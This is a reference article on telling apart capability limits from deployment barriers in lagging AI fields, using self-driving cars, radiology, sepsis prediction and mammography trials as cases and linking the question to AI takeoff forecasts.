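# How to Tell Whether a Lagging AI Domain Is Held Back by Capability or by Deployment

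## What it means for AI to lag because of capability or because of deployment

A lagging domain is a field in which specialists expected artificial intelligence (AI) to match skilled people by a certain date, but people still do most of the work after that date. Driving and reading medical scans are the usual examples. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that at least 700 million people use the leading systems each week and judges that AI as a whole has spread faster than the personal computer did. It also describes the abilities of these systems as "jagged", meaning that a system may do well at a hard task and fail at an easier one. A slow field therefore needs its own explanation, and the two main candidates are limited capability and barriers to deployment.

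A field is capability-limited when the system cannot yet do the whole task to the required standard under real conditions. It is deployment-limited when the system can do the task to that standard, but law, liability, cost, integration into existing equipment and routines, habit or lack of proof keeps people from using it. The two look much alike from outside, since in both cases impressive software is on sale and a person is still doing the job.

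### Capability, reliability and deployment

Capability, in the loose sense, is what a system can do, and researchers usually measure it as an average score on a set of test tasks. Reliability is a separate property. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on practice in aviation, nuclear power and car engineering to divide it into four parts: consistency (repeated attempts give the same result), robustness (performance holds up when conditions shift), predictability (the system's stated confidence matches how often it is right) and safety (failures cause only limited harm).

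Two systems with the same average success rate can differ widely in consistency. Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency by running each task many times, computing (2*p* − 1)² from the share of successes *p*, and averaging over the tasks. Suppose two systems both score 80 percent on 100 tasks. One always succeeds on 80 tasks and always fails on the other 20, so its consistency is 1. The other has an 80 percent chance of success on every task, so its consistency is 0.36. An operator can learn which 20 tasks the first system fails and keep them away from it, but the second system can fail on any task. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of new releases, while accuracy rose much more. Their models were software agents, so the numbers do not carry over to cars or scanners, but the distinction between predictable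 and unpredictable failures does.

When diagnosing a lag, reliability counts as part of capability. A self-driving car that drives well on most days but dangerously on a few cannot do the whole task to the required standard, however good its average performance is. Much confusion comes from calling a system "capable" because it once beat doctors on a benchmark.

Deployment is everything between a working system and its routine use. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (Knight First Amendment Institute), distinguishes four stages: invention (new methods), innovation (products built on them), adoption (a person's or firm's decision to use a product) and diffusion (the wider social process by which use spreads). A lag can start at any stage, but one that starts at innovation is hard to classify, because existing methods might well suffice for a tool that no company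 has built. The field counts as capability-limited for now, since there is no system to deploy and lifting the barriers to use would change nothing. The cause may still be commercial, such as a market too small to recoup the cost of building the tool.

### Two counterfactuals

Two thought experiments make the definitions easier to apply. In the first, the system stays the same but every outside barrier disappears, so regulators permit it, insurers cover it, buyers can afford it and nobody minds using it. In the second, the system improves but every barrier remains. In each case, the question is how much work would move from people to the system at the required standard.

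| Situation | Barriers vanish, system unchanged | System improves, barriers unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Capability-limited | Little work moves | Work moves |
| Deployment-limited | Work moves | Little work moves |
| Both limits bind at once | Little work moves | Little work moves |
| Barriers that yield to better performance | Work moves | Work moves |

The last two rows show why a forecaster needs both experiments. When capability and deployment both hold a domain back, an analyst who imagines only removing the law will see no change and conclude that the law is harmless, even though it would block deployment as soon as the system improved. In the bottom row, the system is just good enough, and the insurer or regulator would be less reluctant if its record were stronger.

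The words "at the required standard" matter, because people sometimes take up a system that does not meet it. Deena Mousa gives an example in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, published in Works in Progress. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration approved early software that marked suspicious spots on mammograms. From 2001 Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, paid radiologists extra for using it, and by 2010 they were using it to read about 74 percent of the country's mammograms. Large studies of ordinary clinics then found that those using the software did more biopsies but detected no more cancers. The software had been approved, paid for and widely used, but it still did not do what its buyers wanted. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018.

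Nobody can run either experiment on a whole country, but an investigator can look for partial versions, such as places with looser rules or trials on new patients. The investigator can then judge how many times more probable each finding is under one explanation than under the other. Statisticians call this figure the likelihood ratio.

### Driving

Cars have driven themselves in demonstrations for decades. In the 1990s a German team under Ernst Dickmanns sent a converted Mercedes long distances through heavy traffic, and Carnegie Mellon University's Navlab 5 vehicle steered itself almost all the way from Pittsburgh to San Diego. In March 2004 DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, held a harder test, a 150-mile race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert. No vehicle finished, and the best covered a little over seven miles. In the next race, in October 2005, five vehicles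 completed a 132-mile course. Google began its own project in 2009 and turned it into a company, Waymo, in 2016.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks started a list of dated predictions in January 2018 because the press and public thought truck-driving jobs were about to disappear, as he recalled in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* (2022). Those jobs did not disappear. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024), authorities ordered early driverless taxis off the streets over traffic jams, interference with emergency crews and occasional injuries to bystanders.

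Paid driverless rides are now ordinary in some American cities. Waymo's paid rides grew from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 a week less than two years later, according to Liberal.gr's *Waymo*, a Greek news report from March 2026. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) counted 14 cities with the service in September, and *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reported the latest expansion at the end of October. Waymo is still small next to Uber, which handles more than a million passenger trips an hour, according to the Greek report, and so matches Waymo's weekly total in under half an hour. Waymo's cars also operate only within an operating domain, the set of streets and conditions in which the company designs and permits them to run.

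### Radiology

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training new radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans, because AI would do the job better within five years, or ten at most. He had some grounds, because image classification had just advanced unusually quickly. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (AI Impacts, 2020) estimates that programs took only three years to get from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one on a large public set of labelled pictures. In 2017, a model called CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists.

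Medical students listened, and graduates of US medical schools filled only 41 percent of American radiology training places in 2020 (Wachter, *Premature Autopsy*, 2026). The products arrived too, and by February 2026 the FDA had authorised 1,357 medical devices that use AI, 1,041 of them for radiology (Eadicicco, *This job has become the ultimate case study*, 2026).

Radiologists, however, are busier than ever. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (July 2026) that their average US pay rose 9 percent to $571,000 in 2025, and that 7,469 posts were open in May 2026, 1,470 of them vacant for more than 60 days. Hinton said in 2025 that his prediction had been about image analysis alone.

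Neither of these well-known figures shows whether capability or deployment is holding AI back. The number of authorised products is weak evidence of capability because most of them only assist a doctor, and Mousa explains that the maker of an assistive tool need only show that it performs as well as tools already on the market. Pay could be high because AI cannot do the work or because the law forbids it, and it also reflects an ageing population that needs more scans. Even a tool that read scans well might raise demand, since faster and cheaper reading leads doctors to order more of them.

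### Why most cases are mixed

Mousa gives three reasons why radiologists still have their jobs. The first is a capability limit, because models that beat doctors on benchmarks do worse in hospitals, with drops of as much as 20 percentage points on scans from elsewhere. The second is a deployment limit, because regulators and insurers are slow to accept software that works without a doctor. The third is that reading scans is only part of the job, 36 percent of working time in a 2012 study of three hospitals. Whether this is a capability or a deployment limit depends on which task the forecaster had in mind. The 36 percent figure is also uncertain. A reader of the article objected that the study's working day included teaching, hands-on procedures and even meals, so a radiologist who mainly reads scans would spend a larger share of the day on images.

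Limits on capability and deployment also produce each other. In the United States, a company that retrains an authorised model needs a new approval, so the tools in hospitals lag behind what laboratories could build. A test of those tools would find a real weakness, caused partly by the rules. Wachter describes a similar problem in which companies have to seek separate approval for each diagnosis, so their products are narrow. In one demonstration, an AI system found a break in one forearm bone but missed a second break an inch away in the other, because its makers had trained it only on the first bone. The training and the approval process are probably both partly at fault, and an assessment of why AI lags has to allow for both causes.

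On Narayanan and Kapoor's account, slow deployment was one cause of slow progress in self-driving capability. Better cars could drive in more realistic conditions, and driving there produced the data for building better cars. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, completed a similar loop in hours. Cars took more than two decades because safety limited how far each round could go beyond the one before. A summary of their argument in Prospect adds that roads have a long tail of unusual situations, which are individually rare but common taken together.

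The mix of capability and deployment limits also changes over time. The self-driving vehicles of 2004 could not cross a desert, so a permit would not have helped them. In the summer of 2026, both limits were visible in California. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyses the company's filings with the state's Public Utilities Commission. Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months, until the end of July, and its weekly rides in July and August were about 9 percent below June's. Hubbard links this dip to the freeway pause, which Waymo imposed itself. Waymo needed the commission's approval to expand its territory, however, and received it in mid-August, bringing the permitted area to 18 counties. By September it was completing about 357,000 driverless rides a week in the state, a record.

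### Why a takeoff forecaster asks

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. Forecasters argue mostly about how fast that will happen, but they don't all measure the same thing. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* collects several definitions, including those of the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Bostrom measures the time from a roughly human-level system to one vastly beyond humanity's combined intellect. He calls takeoff slow if this takes decades or longer, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. Christiano uses economic growth, and calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. If hospitals and regulators held back working systems, they could delay the doublings in Christiano's definition without changing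 the length of takeoff by Bostrom's measure.

Tom Davidson makes the same distinction in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. Capabilities takeoff is how quickly AI's abilities improve around human level, and impact takeoff is how quickly its effects grow. He measures capabilities takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of the world's cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them, whether or not anyone uses it that way. He tentatively guesses this will take about three years. Assuming AI systems do what their makers intend, he expects actual automation to take about ten years to go from 20 percent to more than 95 percent of economic tasks, because new technologies usually spread slowly, threatened workers resist, and people are cautious about handing over decisions.

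If driving turns out to have been limited by capability for most of its history, that would be evidence that AI can take years to get from a beginner's level to that of a dependable expert. AI Impacts, a research group, estimates that programs took around 50 years to get from beginner to superhuman play at chess and more than 30 at Go. Nobody needs a licence to run a chess program, so those delays were matters of capability almost by definition. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, gives a more recent measurement in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which tracks the length of task that a system can complete about half the time. For Tesla's self-driving software, that length doubled about every 20 months, more slowly than in the other fields METR examined.

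Slow progress in self-driving may not generalise to every domain. Davidson expects AI to have an advantage where training data are easy to get and mistakes do little harm, and he gives driving as an example of a task where a mistake may be catastrophic. Slow progress in self-driving is therefore better evidence about surgery, where mistakes can also be catastrophic, than about mathematics or programming.

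If deployment turns out to have held back the scans or the cars, the forecaster learns little about how steeply capability rises. The finding does give a measured example of how long impact lags behind capability, which bears on impact takeoff, but forecasters dispute how well such examples will hold for later systems. Davidson gives a reason for doubt: very capable AI might get past the barriers, for instance by persuading regulators with honest arguments. He also expects few of these barriers inside AI research, where a laboratory can use its own systems without asking a hospital, an insurer or a transport commission. He therefore expects impact to follow capability closely in AI research, where automation would speed up AI progress itself.

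## Setting up the test: the task, the human standard and the predictions

Whether AI is good enough for radiology or driving depends on how the work is defined. An investigator should set the task, the human standard, the operating domain, the cost ceiling and the date before looking at any evidence. Two analysts who set them differently can study the same hospital and correctly reach opposite conclusions.

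### Fixing the task

Companies already sell software for the narrow task of marking lung nodules, small spots that may be early cancer, on chest CT scans. Suppose a hospital finds that one of these products matches a typical radiologist on the hospital's own scans, but does not use it because it does not connect to the image archive. The software would do the work if the connection were fixed, so the task is deployment-limited at that hospital.

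In the 2012 study that Mousa cites, radiologists spent 36 percent of their working day reading scans. Software that read every scan perfectly, at no cost and with full legal approval, would still leave them the other 64 percent. A nodule detector would not cover even the 36 percent, since a chest scan can also show a broken rib or an enlarged heart. Removing every outside barrier would change little, so the job as a whole is capability-limited.

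The choice of task depends on the forecast being tested. Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists was about the whole job, whatever he later said he meant. Davidson's measure of takeoff counts tasks, so someone using his framework needs an answer for each task a radiologist does.

The answer also depends on the human standard. An average driver's crash record includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a car could beat that record while crashing more often than a sober, attentive person. Regulators may also demand more than any human standard. Suppose a country admits only cars ten times safer than its average driver, and a company has one that is twice as safe. That car is deployment-limited if the standard is the average driver, but capability-limited if the standard includes the legal threshold, so it helps to record which standard was used.

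Almost any system reaches the standard in a small enough operating domain, so the domain has to be large enough to matter to the forecast. The date matters because the models that hospitals can buy lag behind those in laboratories. A complete specification might be "In October 2026, can commercially available software mark lung nodules on adult chest CT scans in general hospitals as accurately as a typical radiologist, for no more than the radiologist's time costs?"

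### What a high price shows

The natural cost ceiling is what a buyer now pays a person to do the same task to the same standard. A system that costs more will usually go unused, but its total cost does not show why. The invented figures below describe two products that compete with a radiologist who costs $20 a scan.

| Cost per scan | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | $2 | $2 |
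| Licences, permits and integration | $3 | $19 |
| A person checking the output | $19 | $3 |
| Total | $24 | $24 |

Product A would still cost $21 without its licensing and integration costs, and it would become competitive only if it needed less checking. Its price reflects limited capability, because the buyer is paying a person to make up for the software's unreliability. Product B would cost $5 without its licensing and integration costs, so its high price is a barrier to deployment.

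A law may require a doctor's signature on work that needs no correction, so checking doesn't always mean the system is weak. The investigator can consider whether an operator who had to pay for every mistake would keep the checker if the law didn't require one. If so, the checker's cost counts as a capability limit. Expensive computing or sensors are harder to classify. They are by definition a deployment limit when the system does the task well, but ordinary engineering progress tends to make them cheaper, so a forecaster should record them separately from legal costs.

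Rapid progress can also keep buyers away from a system that already pays for itself. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm that can install AI now, run a pilot, or wait a period before deciding. Installation is a sunk cost, and the installed system captures only a fraction of later improvements unless the firm pays again. In a simplified two-period version with no pilot, discounting or learning on the job, suppose today's AI earns the firm 10 a period, installation costs 12, and the installed system captures a fifth of any improvement. If next period's AI will earn 20, installing now yields 10 − 12 + 12 = 10 and waiting yields 20 − 12 = 8, so the firm installs. If next period's AI will earn 30, installing now yields 10 − 12 + 14 = 12 and waiting yields 30 − 12 = 18, so the firm waits.

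In this example, faster progress delays adoption, even though today's system is as good as before and no law has changed. The lag is a deployment limit because cost and timing keep a useful system out of use. Tewari, who works at a venture investment firm, derives the result from theory. The model leaves out competition, which might push firms to adopt sooner.

### Predictions and likelihood ratios

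Evidence helps only if the investigator has decided beforehand what to expect under each explanation. The economist Dani Rodrik makes this point about growth diagnostics, a method for finding what holds back a country's economy. In *The Why and How of Growth Diagnostics* (2013), he says that choosing a model of the economy commits the analyst to predictions about what the evidence will show.

The clearest way to frame the hypothesis for a lagging AI domain is to ask whether most of the specified work would move to the system if the barriers to deployment vanished. If the answer is no, the domain counts as capability-limited here, even if deployment barriers also hold it back.

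The likelihood ratio measures how far a finding should shift the investigator between a deployment limit and a capability limit. Suppose the investigator starts at even odds, 1 to 1. A regulator then relaxes a rule, and use of the system rises. The investigator judges that this had a 60 percent chance of happening if the domain was deployment-limited and a 15 percent chance if it was capability-limited. The ratio is 60/15 = 4, so the odds of a deployment limit become 4 to 1, a probability of 4/(4 + 1), or 80 percent. An investigator who started at odds of 1 to 4 for a deployment limit would end at even odds.

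If use had not risen, the chance of that result would have been 40 percent under a deployment limit and 85 percent under a capability limit, a ratio of about 0.47. The probability of a deployment limit would then have fallen from 50 percent to 32 percent. Working out both cases in advance makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result.

*The Deployment Wall* (Costa, 2026) argues that deployment is now the binding constraint on AI in large companies. Costa works at HCLTech, a technology services firm, and draws partly on experience of installing such systems. The argument starts from a finding by MIT's Project NANDA that about 95 percent of companies' generative AI pilots had no measurable effect on profit or loss. Costa describes projects passing through six stages, from choosing a model to earning money from it, with some dropping out at each. If 60 percent survived each stage, fewer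 than 5 percent would survive all six. But projects would also drop out if the models made too many mistakes, so the 95 percent figure has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and barely separates a deployment limit from a capability limit. Costa also reports NANDA's finding that the companies that did gain differed from the others in approach, not in model quality. That is better evidence for a deployment limit, although the successful companies may have picked easier tasks.

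The table sets out what to expect from each main kind of evidence.

| Evidence | If capability-limited | If deployment-limited |
|---|---|---|
| Past-data benchmarks and prospective trials | Good scores on old data fall below the human standard on new cases | Performance on new cases stays at the human standard |
| Silent trials | Staff do better than the system on live cases | The system matches staff, but managers leave it switched off |
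| Interventions, disengagements and remote assistance | People step in often, mostly to prevent real errors | People step in rarely, or mostly because a rule requires it |
| Operating experience | Failures exceed the human rate as experience builds up | Failures stay at or below the human rate over a long record |
| Rare cases | Performance collapses on unusual cases | Performance holds, or the system stops safely |
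| Places with looser rules | Use stays low there too | Use is clearly higher there |
| Unsanctioned and consumer use | People try the system and give it up | People keep using it without approval |
| Exits, insurance and investment | Companies leave after technical failures, and insurers charge more than for human work | Companies with working products leave over permits or sales, and insurers charge no more than for human work |
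| Practitioners, buyers and developers | They complain of errors and rechecking | They complain of approval, price and integration |
| Data from use | Performance improves markedly as use grows | Performance met the standard before use became wide |

These are tendencies, and the ratio for each row depends on the case. For example, practitioners may complain of errors under either explanation, because people whose jobs are at stake have reason to notice them.

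A capability shortfall may also be harder to rule out than a deployment problem. In *Finance as the Binding Constraint to Growth*, Cheston, Cunningham and colleagues draw on more than a decade of diagnosing what limits countries' growth, and report that it is often harder to disprove a shortage of finance than to prove one. Lenders everywhere know less than borrowers do, so an analyst who looks for flaws in a financial system will find some. Similarly, a critic can always find mistakes in an AI system, so the test is whether those mistakes are worse than those of the chosen human standard.

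### Tests for a binding constraint

Economists have faced a similar problem with countries. A poor country may have bad roads, few graduates, high taxes and weak courts all at once, and its government cannot fix everything. Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005), in *Growth Diagnostics*, proposed looking for the binding constraint, the one whose removal would do the most good. In their notation, a small change in a distortion τⱼ, such as a tax, changes the welfare *u* of the average person by

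du/dτⱼ = −λⱼ + (side effects on other distorted markets)

where λⱼ is the direct gain from easing that distortion slightly. If the distortion does no harm, λⱼ is zero. They recommend starting with the largest λ, which need not belong to the largest distortion. A country may tax foreign borrowing very heavily, yet gain almost nothing from abolishing the tax if its firms have no good projects to borrow for. Similarly, a law that forbids software to read scans alone may be the most visible barrier in radiology, but repealing it would do little if no hospital trusted the software to work alone.

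*Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth* (Santos and Hani, 2021) sets out four tests for finding a binding constraint, adapted from *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice* (Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner, 2008). The economists designed the tests for countries, and the translation to AI below is this reference's own.

If a shortage of something is holding an economy back, people should be willing to pay a lot for more of it. Brazil and El Salvador both saved little in the 1990s and early 2000s, but Hausmann and colleagues concluded that low savings limited growth in Brazil and not in El Salvador. Brazil paid some of the highest interest rates in Latin America, with a real overnight rate above 30 percent in 1998, while Salvadoran banks had more money than local borrowers wanted.

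For AI, the useful comparison is between what buyers would pay for a better system and what they would pay to overcome a barrier to using the existing one. A hospital that pays heavily for a small gain in accuracy is probably limited by the system's capability. If it instead spends its money on legal advice and on connecting software it already trusts, the limit is probably permission or integration.

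Santos and Hani warn that market prices can mislead when subsidies or rationing distort them. Medicare's extra payment for mammogram software was one such subsidy. In these cases Santos and Hani estimate a shadow price, which is what the thing would be worth to its users without the distortion. They also compare the price with unused supply. If employers pay graduates a high premium while many graduates are out of work, the graduates may lack the right skills, or something may be keeping them from the employers who need them. Similarly, strong demand for automated reading alongside many unused products suggests that the products are not good enough or that buyers cannot get them. Testing the products on the buyers' own cases would distinguish between these explanations.

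One test is whether the outcome responds when a constraint moves. When Salvadorans abroad sent much more money home, domestic saving fell by almost as much and total investment did not visibly change, which fits the view that El Salvador did not lack savings. For AI, the test compares use before and after a model improves under unchanged rules, or before and after a rule changes while the model stays the same.

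Easing one constraint can also make another matter more. The Dominican Republic grew fast for more than a decade after modest reforms, until a banking crisis in 2002. Hausmann and colleagues argue that growth itself had made its weak institutions more costly. Similarly, permits came to matter for driverless cars once the cars drove well enough to operate under them.

Firms will spend money or effort to work around a shortage, and the kind of workaround points to the cause. Workers who use a tool their employer forbids are getting around a rule, while a company that hires remote staff to rescue its vehicles is making up for a weakness in the vehicles.

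If something is the main constraint, those who need it least should do best. Hausmann, quoted by Hahn in *Dani Rodrik on camels and economic growth*, illustrates this test with animals in the Sahara. Camels need little water and thrive there, while hippopotamuses need a great deal and are scarce, which suggests that water is the constraint. If law and liability hold AI back, it should do best in the parts of a field with few rules. If reliability holds it back, it should do best where mistakes do little harm or are easy to catch. Costa concedes that small organisations with simple data and few compliance duties face much less friction with business software, which offers a possible test. If deployment is the constraint, these firms should be getting far more from the same models than large firms do.

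Lawmakers tend to regulate work in which mistakes can do serious harm, so AI may do well in the same places whether capability or deployment is holding it back. Drafting a letter is lightly regulated and mistakes are easy to correct, so success there doesn't favour either explanation. Cases where the level of regulation doesn't match the level of risk are more informative. A vehicle on private land, for instance, may need no road permit but can still injure someone. Even then, the investigator has to check that private land isn't simply an easier place to drive.

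## Comparing past-data benchmarks with prospective trials

Most claims that AI matches skilled people start from a retrospective evaluation, in which researchers run a system on old cases whose answers they already know. A prospective trial uses new cases as they arrive, under a plan the researchers fixed beforehand. Systems usually do worse on new cases, and the size and cause of the drop help show whether capability is the limit.

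### The ladder of tests

Medical researchers have a well-developed sequence of tests, running from cheap and artificial to slow and realistic.

| Test | What researchers do | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test | Run the system on stored cases, often from the hospital that supplied its training data | Whether the system can find the disease at all |
| Test at another site | Run it on cases from a different hospital | Whether its performance carries over to other patients, machines and record-keeping |
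| Reader study | Have doctors and the system judge the same fixed set of cases, or have doctors judge them with and without its help | A direct comparison with a human standard |
| Prospective trial | Run it on new cases as they arrive | Poor images, odd cases and the true rate of disease |
| Randomised trial with outcomes | Assign patients, days or tasks by chance to work with or without the system, then follow what happens | Whether using the system changes results that matter to patients |

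Few medical AI products are tested in randomised trials. Han, Acosta and colleagues (2024), in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, cite a count of nearly 300 AI devices on the US market, of which only a few had been through one. Many developers stop at much weaker tests. Mousa's article in Works in Progress reports that 38 percent of the 2024 models that reported their number of test sites had used data from a single hospital. Published guidance often requires little more. López Medina (2026), in *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI*, reviewed 46 frameworks and judged that only about 11 percent required both independent outside data and attention to how researchers had gathered it.

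Reader studies have their own weakness because people also behave differently in a test. Mousa describes a study that compared 27 doctors' accuracy on a standard set of test mammograms with their accuracy on real patients and found a correlation close to zero. A program that beats radiologists in a reader study may therefore not beat them at work, where they may do better or worse than they did in the test.

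### Why scores fall

One cause is how developers select images. They usually keep only those on which two or three experts agree, or for which a laboratory confirmed the diagnosis, and leave out those that are dark, blurred or taken at an odd angle. As a result, the test over-represents cases that doctors already find easy. Mousa describes an algorithm that could spot pneumonia on chest X-rays but faltered when the disease was mild or when another lung condition resembled it.

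Past-data benchmarks can also suffer from label leakage, which happens when the stored data contain a clue to the answer that would not be available in time to help. Suppose a model predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and one of its inputs is whether the patient is on antibiotics. Doctors give antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the model can score well on old records by repeating the doctor's suspicion, but it would be of little use as an early warning.

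Hospitals also differ in their scanners, their patients and the way they record data. A model may learn patterns specific to one hospital along with signs of the disease, and new scans may show objects that its training images lacked. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding because of the bright streaks they leave on the image.

The rarity of disease lowers one important measure even when the system works exactly as well as before. Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. A doctor looking at an alarm wants to know something else, namely how likely it is that this patient is ill. That figure is the positive predictive value (PPV), and it depends on the prevalence *p*, the share of tested people who have the disease:

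PPV = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

The table applies a test with 90 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity to 10,000 people.

| | Prevalence 50% | Prevalence 1% |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 5,000 | 100 |
| Correct alarms | 4,500 | 90 |
| False alarms | 500 | 990 |
| Positive predictive value | 90% | 8.3% |

Researchers often build test sets in which disease is far more common than in a clinic, so that they have enough sick patients to measure. If a model's alarms were nearly always right on the test set, almost all of them may still be false in the clinic. A radiologist with the same sensitivity and specificity would raise just as many false alarms on the same patients. A low positive predictive value (the share of alarms that are correct) is therefore evidence of limited capability only if people do better at the same prevalence.

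### A good score on past data and a poor result on new patients

Epic Systems sells electronic record software to hospitals, and in 2018 it released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues checked it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7 percent of which involved sepsis.

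The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Fierce Healthcare reported an AUC of 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model caught 33 percent of sepsis cases, and only 12 percent of its alerts were right. Rarity can explain a low share of correct alerts but not a low AUC, which does not depend directly on how common the disease is.

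Part of the gap came from the definition of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but had identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning. The model also performed poorly elsewhere. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reports a pooled AUC of 0.65 across three outside studies covering 922,754 cases, though the results varied greatly between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises research on nine hospitals, which found that the model did worse where patients were sicker, possibly because sepsis is harder to tell apart from their other illnesses.

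A drop like this from old records to new patients points to a capability limit. An investigator should still check that both tests defined the disease the same way and that the hospital installed the software correctly.

The model has also improved. Epic released a second version in 2022 that each hospital could tune on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the new version beat the old one at every site. They suggest that the first version may have performed worse because it used antibiotics as an input and learned a non-clinical definition of sepsis.

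Even so, at an alert threshold that caught 60 percent of sepsis cases, 13 to 26 percent of flagged patients had sepsis. Cleveland's hospital system had the lowest rate of sepsis but did better on this measure than Michigan, because the model wrongly flagged 4 percent of Cleveland's patients without sepsis and 17 percent of Michigan's. The score needed to catch 60 percent of cases ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100, so a threshold that suits one hospital could fail at another. The results also leave out the 10 to 30 percent of sepsis patients at each site who became ill within the first hour, before a blood count was available.

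In August 2025 more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version. As with the early mammogram software, wide use is weak evidence of quality, especially when a system comes bundled with software the buyer already has.

### Trials of AI alone and trials of AI helping a person

A trial can compare AI with a clinician, or a clinician who has AI with one who does not. Only the first kind directly tests whether software could take over the work, but forecasters often treat the two as the same. Han and colleagues found 86 randomised trials published between January 2018 and November 2023, and most tested AI as an aid to clinicians.

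| Comparison | Trials | Better | No worse, by design | No significant effect | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone against clinicians | 8 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| AI system against routine care | 20 | 16 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Clinicians with AI against clinicians without | 58 | 46 | 2 | 10 | 0 |

Of the 86 trials, 81 percent had a favourable main result. That figure probably overstates the technology's success, since researchers and journals are less inclined to publish failures. Fifty-four of the trials took place at a single centre, and the median trial had 359 patients. More than half measured diagnostic performance, such as how many growths a doctor found, rather than whether patients fared better. Among the 52 trials that measured time, 18 found that AI significantly shortened the work and 13 that it lengthened it, although all five radiology trials that reported time found a saving.

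Software's success in assisting doctors is weak evidence of how well it would work alone. Suppose a doctor finds 80 of 100 cancers and a program finds only 60, but those 60 include 15 of the 20 that the doctor missed. A doctor who accepted every correct prompt would find 95, but the program alone would find 20 fewer than the doctor alone.

When people fail with an AI's assistance, the result is just as hard to interpret, because they may have misused a good system. Mousa describes a 2004 trial in which 20 breast-screening specialists read mammograms with computer prompts and found barely half of the cancers. Another group read the same films without prompts and found 68 percent. The gap was widest where the software had missed the cancer, which suggests that the doctors took the absence of a prompt as reassurance. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, conclude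 that simply combining people with AI often produces worse results than the better of the two alone. They caution that the largest analysis behind this conclusion mostly covers simpler systems than today's.

Trials of AI alone need a different check, a count of the cases the system declined. IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease, is one of the few systems the FDA allows to work without a doctor. It accepts only adults with no earlier diagnosis of the disease, needs two photographs of a set resolution, and must stop and refer the patient if glare, small pupils or poor focus spoil the image. Its accuracy applies only to the patients it accepts. If it turned away a fifth of a clinic's patients, someone would still have to examine them, and a forecaster should count those exams as work the system cannot do.

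### A good trial and little use

The strongest randomised evidence in cancer screening comes from Sweden's MASAI trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results for 105,934 women who joined in 2021 and 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard there. In the other group, a commercial program scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

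The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next screening round. This is a stricter measure than the number of cancers found at screening, because a programme can raise that number by finding slow-growing tumours that would never have caused harm. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a ratio of 0.88. The researchers had decided beforehand to call AI no worse if they could rule out an increase of 20 percent or more. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI met that criterion. But the interval also includes 1, so the trial did not establish the 12 percent cut in AusDoc's headline.

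AI-supported screening had a sensitivity of 80.5 percent, compared with 73.8 percent for standard reading, and both had a specificity of 98.5 percent. These rates imply that about 30 percent of women with a positive result had cancer when AI was used, compared with about 25 percent with standard reading. Screening programmes accept a positive predictive value of that size from human readers, so a similar value should not count against software.

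Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* also reports that the AI group had 29 percent more cancers detected and 44 percent less reading work. Because at least one radiologist still read every mammogram, the reading work could not have fallen by more than 50 percent. MASAI is thus good evidence that the program can replace the second reader on most mammograms, but it did not test whether the program could replace both readers.

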